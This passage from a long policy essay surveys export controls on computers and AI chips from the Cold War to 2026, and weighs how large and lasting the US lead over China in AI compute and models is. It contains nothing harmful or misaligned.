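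France also had substitutes. In the mid-1970s it asked for another advanced Control Data machine, and Kissinger recommended the sale in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford*. He wrote that if the United States refused, the French might try to combine several less advanced US computers they already had. A refusal might slow their nuclear forces but would not stop them. By then the US government had reversed its policy more broadly, and President Nixon had begun to help the French programme in secret, as described in the Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975*.

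The refusal also strengthened the argument in Paris for an independent computer industry. In 1966 De Gaulle's government launched a programme to build one. *Plan Calcul* (2022) places the programme's history in the context of his Cold War foreign policy. The programme ended in the 1970s without producing a French rival to IBM. A government may well respond to denial by trying to build its own industry, but the industry may not succeed.

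### CoCom

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, began work in Paris in 1950. Its members, eventually most of NATO plus Japan and Australia, kept common lists of goods they would not sell to communist countries. A member needed the consent of all the others to make an exception for an important item. CoCom was not based on a treaty, and each government enforced the lists through its own laws.

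The best-known breach of the export controls shows how much they depended on the least careful member. In the early 1980s a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba shipped the Soviet Union large milling machines that could shape submarine propellers very precisely, and the Norwegian arms company Kongsberg supplied the controllers. The exporters told their governments that the machines were simpler models. Better propellers make less noise, so the sale helped the Soviet Union hide submarines that its second-strike capability partly relied on, although Soviet designers had already begun to make them quieter.

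The Soviet bloc stayed years behind in computers throughout CoCom's existence, though it is hard to say how much of the gap CoCom caused. The shortages fell mostly on civilian industry, so CoCom placed a heavy burden on the Soviet economy but did less to stop the Soviet Union from building weapons.

CoCom closed in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, lets each member decide what to sell, so the United States later had to negotiate separately with the Dutch and the Japanese over chipmaking tools.

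### The supercomputer limits of the 1990s

After the Cold War, the United States still required licences for sales of powerful computers to countries such as China and Russia. But ordinary computers were improving so fast that each limit soon covered machines with no special military importance. In *Building on the Basics* (1995), a study for the US government, Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart proposed a way to tell when a limit no longer made sense.

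One method of setting export limits on computers starts with the most powerful machines that nobody can realistically control. A machine is hard to control if it is small and cheap, dealers sell it by the thousand, and the buyer can upgrade it without the maker's help. The performance of such machines is the floor for any limit, because a rival can get that much computing whatever the rules are. The next step is to list the military tasks that need more computing than this. A limit above the floor achieves nothing if there are no such tasks, but it may be worth having if there are some and the rival has the skills to carry them out.

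The study put the floor for enforceable controls at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) in 1995 and expected it to reach about 7,000 by 1997. In October 1995 the Clinton administration announced limits for China and Russia of 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military buyers. Congress's audit agency objected in 1998 that the study had little evidence that machines at this level were beyond control. By 2002 the US government had raised the limit to 190,000 MTOPS. Buyers had also learned to wire cheap computers together, so limits on single machines became less effective each year.

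AI chips get a mixed result on the same test. A server with eight of them fits in a van, which makes it about as hard to control as a 1990s workstation. But training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips working together and as much electricity as a town uses, which would be much harder for a smuggler to supply or hide. Miller concedes that most weapons run on simple chips, so the controls matter militarily only to the extent that large AI models do.

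### Ishihara's threat

In 1989 Japanese companies made most of the world's memory chips, and the politician Shintaro Ishihara thought this gave Japan power over the United States. In *The Japan That Can Say No*, a book of essays by him and Akio Morita, the chairman of Sony, Ishihara argued that American nuclear missiles relied on Japanese chips for their accuracy. If Japan sold its chips to the Soviet Union and stopped selling them to the United States, he wrote, this would upset the whole military balance.

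Ishihara was right that there were few suppliers, but he overlooked how quickly the United States could find others. Micron and Texas Instruments still made memory chips there, and a missile force needs very few of them. Within about four years, Samsung of South Korea had become the largest producer of memory chips. The Soviet Union would also have had to design new weapons around the chips. Japan could hardly have carried out the threat, because it depended on the United States for its defence.

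The Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan are in a similar position today. Each could interrupt the supply of advanced chips, and each relies on American protection. This reliance is a large part of why the United States can treat their chokepoints as partly its own. If a US government made these allies doubt that protection, it would also weaken its influence over the chip supply.

### US controls from 2022 to 2026

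On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require licences for sales to China of advanced AI chips and the tools to make them. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, a chip needed a licence if its performance score was 4,800 or more and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The score was the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Nvidia's A100 needed a licence because it performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of 4,992, and its links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

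The rule covered only chips that met conditions on both processor performance and link speed, so Nvidia could escape it by changing one of them. It slowed the links to 400 gigabytes a second, left the processor unchanged and sold China the resulting chips as the A800 and H800. According to SemiAnalysis, hundreds of thousands of them reached China. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

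In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the link speed from the test and added performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. This stops companies from avoiding the limit by splitting one powerful chip into several small ones. According to TrendForce, a market research firm, the rule now covered any chip with a score of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. It also covered chips with a score of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 and 3.2. *BIS updated public information page on export controls* (2022), which the agency later extended to cover these changes, adds that Chinese companies' subsidiaries in any foreign country now needed licences too.

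Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell just under both thresholds, with a score of 2,368 against 2,400 and a density of about 2.9 against 3.2. Its processor is weak, but its memory is faster than that of the H100, Nvidia's best chip when the controls began. The H20 is therefore poor for training a model but good for running one. The figures below come from Nvidia's specifications.

| Chip | Score | Link speed, GB/s | Memory speed, GB/s | Sale to China |
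|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | About 2,000 | Licence needed from October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | About 2,000 | Free until October 2023 |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | About 3,350 | Free until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | Free until April 2025, then blocked, then licensed from that summer |
| H200 | About 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 | Case by case from January 2026 |

In December 2024, BIS banned sales to China of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from HBM2E and later generations. According to CSIS, Huawei's best AI processor then depended on HBM2E from Samsung. BIS also put more foreign-made chipmaking tools under US control and added 140 companies to its blacklist.

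In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen partner countries could buy advanced chips freely, most others would get a capped amount of computing power, and China, Russia and North Korea would get almost nothing. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

The second Trump administration has both tightened and loosened the controls. It blocked sales of the H20 chip in April 2025, reversed that decision in July, and in August approved sales on condition that the US government received 15 per cent of the proceeds. Meanwhile, China had held up exports of rare earth magnets, which are used in motors and weapons. China dominates their production, so the US could not quickly replace them. The US had imposed a licence requirement on chip design software, which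 China could not quickly replace either. BIS dropped that requirement in July after China agreed to resume licensing the magnets for US companies, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The United States loosened its export controls the most in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case approval for chips that score under 21,000 and have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The new score ceiling is more than four times the old limit of 4,800, and the H200 easily qualifies. Shipments of any one chip to China may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States, and an American laboratory must test samples first. The US government also charges a 25 per cent tariff on the chips when they pass through the country on their way from Taiwan.

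Few of the approved chips have reached Chinese data centres. BIS approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to send, according to congressional records reported in Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Tencent's share was 150,000 and Alibaba's 75,000. In July a US commerce official still called the exports trivial (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter to 25 October, or about 80,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 each, and stopped shipping.

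By then the Chinese government was the main obstacle. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, says Beijing had restricted imports of the H200 to reduce its dependence on US technology. Around 600,000 of the chips were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong. $2.4 billion would buy far fewer than that, so either Nvidia had not counted most of them as sales that quarter or the 600,000 figure is too high.

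The most recent change restricts renting computing power abroad. Until November 2026, a Chinese company could lawfully train a model on Nvidia's best chips in a Malaysian data centre, for example. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide Chinese-headquartered companies with computing power above a total score of 12 million. That is about 760 H200s, enough for much research but far too few to train a leading model. Data centres that already rent out more have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

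### Chinese production and smuggling

McGuire compared American and Chinese chip production for 2025 in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. The Commerce Department thought Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips that year, and a press report implied 300,000, with 600,000 to follow in 2026. Nvidia expected to make about 5 million, each five or six times as powerful as Huawei's. If Huawei made 300,000 chips in 2025, Nvidia would produce 80 to 100 times as much computing power.

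McGuire expected the gap to grow. Huawei planned no chip better than its best existing one until late 2027, when Nvidia's would be 26 times as powerful. If Nvidia made 7 to 8 million of those, Huawei would need about 200 million chips to match it. McGuire assumed that 30 per cent of Huawei's chips would survive fabrication and 75 per cent of those would survive packaging. On those assumptions, and if half of SMIC's advanced capacity went to phones and other products, China would need 11 million wafers a year, nearly two-thirds of what TSMC makes for the whole world.

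These numbers exaggerate the gap somewhat. McGuire assumes for simplicity that both companies make only their best chips, which he admits is probably wrong. Nvidia also sells to the whole world, whereas Huawei sells mainly in China, and the comparison leaves out China's other chip designers. McGuire helped write the controls and wants them to have worked. But even if he overstates the gap by a factor of five, Nvidia still makes at least 16 times as much computing power as Huawei.

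Smuggling closes part of the gap. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as their middle figure. The range is wide because nobody counts smuggled chips. The middle figure would be roughly half to two-thirds of the number of chips Huawei made in 2025, and the smuggled chips were mostly better. CSIS cites investigations that found single orders worth more than $100 million, including whole servers.

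Huawei also obtained some of its own chips in violation of export controls. It used other design companies as a front to order processors from TSMC, according to the Congressional Research Service. This makes Chinese output harder to judge, because chips that seem to show SMIC's progress may have been made in Taiwan.

The case that prompted the November 2026 rule involves Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to US chips (McQue, 2026, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*). Its deals with Nvidia came to $12 billion, and some of the chips may have gone to China (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). At $30,000 a chip, $12 billion would buy 400,000 chips. If even a quarter of them served Chinese customers, Megaspeed would have supplied the equivalent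 of roughly a third to a half of Huawei's 2025 production.

### Whether the controls hold China back

McGuire argues for the controls on the grounds that their effect grows even if the rules stay the same. In 2025 a company could still build a good model with fairly few chips, so he was not surprised when DeepSeek did. As leading models need more computing power, the same shortage holds a company back more. He points out that DeepSeek, Alibaba and the Chinese government all say they lack computing power, and he has no doubt that China would otherwise be building some of the world's largest data centres.

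Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations supported US controls on chip exports to China in 2022 and now has doubts. He says Chinese models are only months behind, and a country can make up for a gap of that size by putting AI to use quickly. He also thinks the controls are close to unenforceable, because about three US officials are assigned to look for banned goods headed for China.

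Other critics say that the controls strengthen the industry they are supposed to hold back. A Chinese internet company that can buy from Nvidia has little reason to put up with Huawei's chips and software. If it can't, it buys from Huawei, which gets revenue and bug reports from the company's engineers. As Flamm pointed out about the Soviet Union, chipmakers learn by producing in volume, and a protected home market gives them volume. On this view, selling to China would keep it dependent on American chips. Nvidia has made this argument for years and has a financial interest in it.

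Much of the evidence that people quote is consistent with the controls either working or backfiring. In both cases, Chinese companies would be short of chips and Huawei would be trying to make more. Telling the two apart requires knowing whether Chinese chips are improving faster than they would have without the controls, and there are a few ways to investigate this.

Huawei's record is the clearest evidence that denial has worked, at least for five years. In 2019 Huawei designed what was on paper the most powerful AI chip in the world, and TSMC made it. After the United States cut Huawei off from TSMC, Huawei made no AI chips until 2024, according to McGuire in ChinaTalk, and the ones it made then were substantially worse than Nvidia's. Huawei could still design chips but lacked a good enough factory.

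The timing of Chinese policy also counts against the critics, because China set out to build its own chip industry while it could still buy chips freely from abroad. In 2014, eight years before the controls, it set a goal of having a world-leading chip industry by 2030. It was already equipping factories quickly before the controls began. The Congressional Research Service reports that US exports of chipmaking tools to China rose from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021.

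When the United States relaxed its controls, Beijing raised security concerns about the H20 and held back the H200, even though Chinese companies were short of computing power. This is evidence against the theory that sales create dependence. If the controls were driving China's effort to replace American chips, allowing sales should have weakened that effort. A critic could reply that the controls had already destroyed trust, because after 2022 no Chinese government would rely on an American supplier again. That may be true, but in that case selling the chips now would not restore the trust.

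The long-run effect of export controls is uncertain, because they can hold a country back at first and strengthen it later. As an invented example, suppose controls halve the computing power that China can add each year, but the protected market raises the growth of its production from 40 per cent a year to 60. China then gains about 14 per cent a year (1.6 / 1.4 ≈ 1.14) relative to where it would have been under free trade. After a little over five years, it adds as much computing power each year as it would have without the controls, and after that it adds more. The case for controls is therefore stronger if the decisive period for AI comes before about 2030 than if the contest lasts decades.

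If SMIC is still making 7-nanometre chips on foreign machines in 2028, the export controls will have held for longer than most critics expected. If it is by then producing a newer generation in volume with Chinese lithography machines and Chinese high-bandwidth memory, the critics will have a much stronger case. Production volumes are much better evidence than announcements of new chips, because the difficulty is in making millions of them.

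### Taiwan as a prize and a vulnerability

Nvidia's chips come mostly from Taiwan, which China claims as its own and which lies about 130 kilometres from the mainland at the nearest point. TSMC makes roughly nine-tenths of the world's most advanced processors. China could seemingly solve its chip problem by taking the factories.

If China seized TSMC's factories in Taiwan, it probably could not run them. They need constant deliveries of chemicals from Japan, spare parts from the United States and the Netherlands, and help from ASML's engineers, all of which would stop in a war. Many of TSMC's engineers might leave or refuse to work. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave the factories inoperable.

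China could gain on the United States even if a war stopped Taiwan's chip factories. Suppose the United States and its allies get 20 units of new computing power a year from Taiwan and 2 from elsewhere, while China makes 1 at home. If the Taiwanese factories stop, the ratio falls from 22:1 to 2:1. The chips already in American data centres would keep running for years, and China would lose the many ordinary chips it still buys from Taiwan. Even so, the more the American lead depends on Taiwan, the more of it a war could remove.

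A blockade might be enough for China to threaten Taiwan's chip factories, without landing troops or firing on the buildings. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel and stores less than two weeks' supply of natural gas, which generates a large part of its electricity.

Some people in Taiwan have long hoped that the island's chip factories protect it, because China needs the chips and the United States would fight to keep them. Export controls now bar TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers, so China has less to lose if TSMC stops making them altogether. TSMC has also begun to produce advanced chips in Arizona, where it is building factories. These make the United States less vulnerable to losing Taiwan's chips, which also gives it less reason to defend the island.

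Chips are unlikely to be Beijing's main motive. Its claim to Taiwan is decades older than TSMC, and a war would be ruinous for China too. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war would cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's annual output. But the chip factories raise the stakes for both China and the United States, and the dispute over Taiwan is the most likely way for a contest over computing power to become a confrontation between the two nuclear powers.

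## How large a lead in AI is and how long it lasts

The shift claim assumes that a state can win a lead in AI and keep it. The lead could be in installed compute, the quality of the best model, or how much the economy and armed forces use AI. A state can have one of these without the others. Britain invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but its navy led the world in battleships and at first wanted carriers mainly to launch spotter planes for the battleships. The Japanese and American navies used the carrier as a mobile airfield and changed naval warfare. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) warns that the United States could make Britain's mistake with AI.

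A lead in the use of AI is harder to measure than a lead in compute or model quality. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, a data collection from the US research group Epoch AI, China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. But revenue is a poor guide to use, because many Chinese developers give their models away. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has 345 million monthly users.

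### Installed compute

Companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so customs records show roughly where the chips go. Epoch AI used these records and estimates of China's own production to calculate that 72 per cent of the AI compute delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. The American share is rising and reached 78 per cent of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, but they are less powerful on average.

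Smuggling makes the Chinese figure uncertain. In a separate count by owner, Epoch AI found that, excluding smuggled chips, Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same work. Its middle estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by then, about a third of all the compute in the country, which would raise the companies' share to about 7.5 per cent. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including its share of servers and cooling, that is about a million chips. Epoch AI's highest estimate of smuggling, 1.6 million H100-equivalents, would raise the Chinese companies' share to only about 11 per cent.

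China is much closer to the United States in data centre capacity than in AI compute. Everlyn and colleagues count 56 gigawatts of data centre capacity of all kinds in the United States and more than 24 in China, a ratio of a little over two to one, compared with seven to one for AI compute. China therefore has the buildings and electricity for many more AI chips than it can make or buy under US export controls.

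The gap is wider at the largest sites. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is one of China's largest AI data centres. They counted the cooling units in satellite images, because the heat a building can shed limits the electricity its chips can use. They then used Huawei's sales over time to infer which chips filled the buildings. They estimated that the campus held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, or 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, updated on 27 November, lists the American site at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, which would lower Horinger's share to about 5.5 per cent.

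Horinger is about 27 months behind the world's largest site, since the record was already 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024. Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months since then. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will have 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, when it would be about three years behind. Comparing single sites somewhat exaggerates the national gap, because a company can spread work over several sites and two other Chinese data centres may be slightly larger than Horinger. Large sites matter most for training, which needs fast links between the chips.

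A lead in installed chips would fade quickly if the leader lost its supply of new ones. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5 times a year. At that rate, chips sold in the past year make up about 60 per cent of all the computing power ever sold, and today's stock would be 16 per cent of the total after two years. Forecasts of China's future supply differ. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that China's share of AI compute, measured by power, will rise from about 11 per cent to 15 per cent by 2031. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to fall from just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 to around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips.

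### The best model

The gap between the best American and Chinese models is much smaller than the gap in compute. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one index. Every model that set a new record on it between 2023 and the end of 2025 was American, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models reached the same scores seven months later on average. The lag ranged from four to fourteen months.

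Tests in 2026 gave similar results. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same model and another Chinese one, GLM-5.2, on hacking tasks. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*, AISI found that they matched American models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

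The Chinese company Moonshot then announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. The model beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at coding the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) notes that, of the 35 tests for which Moonshot published results, Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on only 12.

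Kimi K3 was much further behind at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which the model had to break into a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The testers also asked it to turn 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome into working attacks. It never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so in 20 cases on average. Kimi K3 still did better than any earlier open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), and it completed the network attack in one of ten attempts.

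These comparisons cover released models, so the real American lead is longer if US companies hold back better models than Chinese companies do. The lead may also be growing again. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) warned in late November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

The gap between American and Chinese models looks smaller in percentages than in months. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's AI Index had found a difference of 2.7 per cent between the best models from each country. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 per cent in October. But a small difference in score can take a long time to close. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 144.6 on Epoch AI's index in December 2025, 6 per cent less than the best American model, Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI's o3 had passed DeepSeek's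 score seven and a half months earlier. Percentages of such an index mean little because its zero point is arbitrary. On ordinary tests, the gap has to shrink as both models approach full marks.

Percentages can still show a trend if the method stays the same. Bloomberg Intelligence's measure of the gap between the US and China averaged 10 to 15 per cent over a year and then fell to 6 per cent in June 2026, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). That agrees with AISI's finding that the lag shortened in the first half of the year.

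Measuring the gap in months also has a weakness, because models improve in jumps. In 2026, the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 index points, according to Epoch AI. But the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so 8 points is nearly seven months of progress. Both figures can be right, because a new open-weight model may match a four-month-old closed model just as the closed model's developer releases a much better one.

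### How followers catch up

The easiest way to catch up is to read published research. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in 2017, and anyone could build one. Companies have since become more secretive, but a rival can learn a lot just from seeing that something works. In September 2024, OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, without explaining how it had trained them. Four months later, DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, and published the method.

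Open-weight models let other countries skip training their own. The best ones come from China, so they do more to narrow the gap between the two leaders and everyone else than the gap between the leaders themselves. But users still need chips to run them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each. Holding the model in memory requires ten Nvidia H200 chips, and serving many users at once requires far more.

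In distillation, the copier sends the stronger model many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This saves money because the answers contain the results of expensive trial and error. For example, a developer might have its model attempt a hard problem 1,000 times and reward the few attempts that succeed. The copier can then get a good solution by asking that model once.

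Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling a model from Anthropic, and The Decoder suggests that this may explain Kimi K3's poor results at hacking. American companies block many requests for help with hacking, and AISI and CAISI had to switch off these safeguards to measure what the American models could do. A company copying the public versions would get many good answers about web design but few about attacking a browser. If this is what happened, distillation closes the gap more slowly in some skills that an armed force would want than in those that companies sell freely. The evidence is circumstantial, though, and a company short of chips might also have chosen to use them for skills that more customers want.

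Espionage could eliminate the lag at once. A finished model is a file, and one the size of Kimi K3 would take about three hours to copy over a connection of one gigabit a second. Unlike the Soviet spies who stole chips that their factories could not reproduce, someone who steals a model's parameters can run the model the same day if they have enough chips. They would have to steal the next model too, unless they also stole the training methods. Engineers who remember those methods can take them to another employer. In 2024, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies.

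Followers also benefit from falling costs. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year, or about 19 per cent a month. At that rate, a country seven months behind pays what the leader paid seven months ago, which is about 4.5 times what the leader pays now for the same result (13 to the power of 7/12). It would pay 2.4 times as much with a lag of four months and about 20 times as much with a lag of fourteen.

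This calculation assumes that the follower lags as far behind on price as on quality, which isn't always true. According to Axios, Kimi K3 ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best model until June, in a general comparison based on users' votes, and cost 40 per cent less. The follower also cannot buy the leader's latest abilities from its own companies at any price until they catch up.

The penalty, whatever its exact size, does not last long for any particular ability. If the trend continues, a task that costs $1,000 today will cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two years. A lead in AI therefore matters most when the result depends on being better than the opponent at that moment. A seven-month lead may be enough to find and use flaws in a rival's software before the rival fixes them. A lead matters much less for planning supply routes or translating intercepted messages, where an army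 mainly needs a model that is good enough.

### How a lead could grow

A lead in compute matters more as AI does more of the work. If two countries have the same model and one has seven times as much compute, that country can run about seven times as many copies, for example to search for software flaws, analyse satellite images or design drones. If it also pays 4.5 times less for the same result, it could in principle do about 30 times as much AI work. The real figure would be lower, because some of the saving comes from better chips, which the compute figures already include.

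Epoch AI finds that the companies with the best models probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, though OpenAI and Anthropic are adding compute faster than the world as a whole. Within a few years, these two may have so much of the total that their compute can grow only as fast as chip production. Progress at the frontier could then slow down, which would help followers catch up.

AI that speeds up AI research could widen a leader's advantage in ability even if its lead in time stays the same. Suppose a leader is seven months ahead of its rival and both have been improving at the same speed. The leader then builds a model that doubles the speed of its research. By the time the rival builds an equally good model seven months later, the leader has made as much progress as it used to make in fourteen months. The gap in ability has doubled, but the rival still reaches each level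 of ability seven months after the leader. If the speed-up were tenfold, those seven months would contain nearly six years of progress at the old speed.

So the lag in months could stay the same while the leader moved much further ahead. The example assumes that the rival can later get the same speed-up. A rival with a seventh of the compute might get a smaller one, since it could run fewer AI researchers and fewer experiments. A rival that stole the leader's model would get the speed-up much sooner.

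The evidence on whether AI has begun to speed up its own development is mixed, even within one company. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and investment in the organisation. But in an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*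 (2026).

The two statements may be compatible. AI can contribute a lot to each new model without raising the overall pace if improvements are also becoming harder to find and would otherwise have slowed the company down. Something may also have changed between October and late November, although that is a short time for a trend to appear. The October report deserves more weight for the period it covers because it is based on measurements rather than the opinion given in the interview.

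Epoch AI's index of model capabilities also suggests that AI has not yet greatly sped up its own development. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the top score has risen by a nearly steady 14 points a year. Models without step-by-step reasoning improved by 6 points a year, so the new method raised the pace more visibly than AI's help with research has. Progress may still have accelerated somewhat, because points may be harder to gain higher up the index.

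### First-mover advantage

Horowitz argued in 2018 that commercial technologies spread fast and so give little lasting advantage to the country that has them first. Railways let nineteenth-century armies move and mass much larger forces, but companies built them almost everywhere because carrying goods was profitable, and no country could stay far ahead for long. Stealth aircraft, by contrast, have no civilian market, are expensive and complicated, and have proved unusually hard to copy. Horowitz thought AI was more like electricity or the combustion engine than like a weapon. If armed forces could use roughly the same AI as businesses, companies in countries such as Brazil, Germany, Japan and Singapore might lead or follow quickly, and the military gap between the United States and China might narrow.

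He also described two conditions, either of which would give the first to adopt the technology a larger advantage and leave the competition mostly among the United States, China and Russia. One is that the most important military uses, such as software that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed, have no civilian equivalent, so rivals would have to steal or reinvent them. The other is that advanced AI needs so much computing power that only the richest companies and countries can afford it.

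As of 2026, Chinese developers match American models within months, largely because AI is a commercial technology whose products and methods are hard to keep secret. But the United States and China together have about 82 per cent of the compute delivered since 2022, and Russia is not a serious competitor in compute. No company in Brazil, Germany, Japan or Singapore has built a model that leads the world. Price limits almost every country except the two leading powers. Export controls limit China's compute more than price does.

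Computing power now limits the spread of trained AI systems more than Horowitz expected. He wrote that running a finished algorithm takes far less computing power than training it, so a trained system could spread like other software. A single answer still takes very little, but companies now run models for hundreds of millions of people and let them work on a task for hours, which takes an enormous amount of computing power in total. A country can therefore copy a model in an afternoon and still lack the computing power to use it on its rival's scale.

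There is less evidence on the condition about military uses, because armed forces keep their best systems secret. Kimi K3's failure at the hardest hacking tasks is weak evidence that dangerous skills spread more slowly than commercial ones. But AISI estimates that other Chinese models are four to seven months behind in such skills, which is no more than the lag in general ability.

Armed forces usually take years to buy a new system, test it and train people to use it. A seven-month lead in models would be gone before most of them had finished this process, unless AI had begun to speed up its own development by then. The lead in compute should last longer, as long as the United States and its partners keep control of the supply of new chips. So for now, the United States is more likely to gain a lasting advantage over China from running more AI than from having better models.

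## Turning an AI lead into national strength

The United States can run much more AI than China, and its best models are several months ahead. This lead makes the country stronger only if it uses AI to grow its economy faster, produce more or equip its armed forces better. *Superpowers and AGI* (Center for a New American Security, 2026) argues that even AGI would not bring dominance automatically. A state that had it would still need to find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives, and it might sometimes fail to find them.

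### Leading industries and general-purpose technologies

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares two explanations of how new technology lifts one great power above another. The usual explanation is based on leading sectors, which are new, fast-growing industries. A country invents the key product, dominates the industry while it has few competitors, and uses the profits to pull ahead. On this account, the country's advantage comes early and from a few industries.

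Ding thinks general-purpose technologies matter more. These are technologies, such as electricity, that improve many sectors as they spread. The gains arrive decades after the invention and go to the country whose ordinary businesses adopt the technology most widely, which may not be the country that invented it. Adoption requires many competent engineers to adapt the technology to each kind of work.

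A country can gain more from using a technology widely than from selling it, because most of its economy lies outside the industry that makes the technology. Suppose a country's AI industry makes up 2 per cent of its economy. If the industry doubles in size, the economy grows by 2 per cent. If AI makes the other 98 per cent of the economy 10 per cent more productive, the economy grows by almost 10 per cent, regardless of which country invented the AI.

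Ding told ECIPE (2025), a think tank in Brussels, that he had studied earlier technological revolutions for lessons about AI and that all the evidence pointed away from the standard explanation. Britain led the world in cotton textiles and also used machinery very widely, so its rise in the first Industrial Revolution fits both explanations. Ding argues that the widespread use of machinery mattered more. France had excellent scientists and elite engineering schools, but Britain had far more mechanics who could build, install and repair machines in ordinary workshops.

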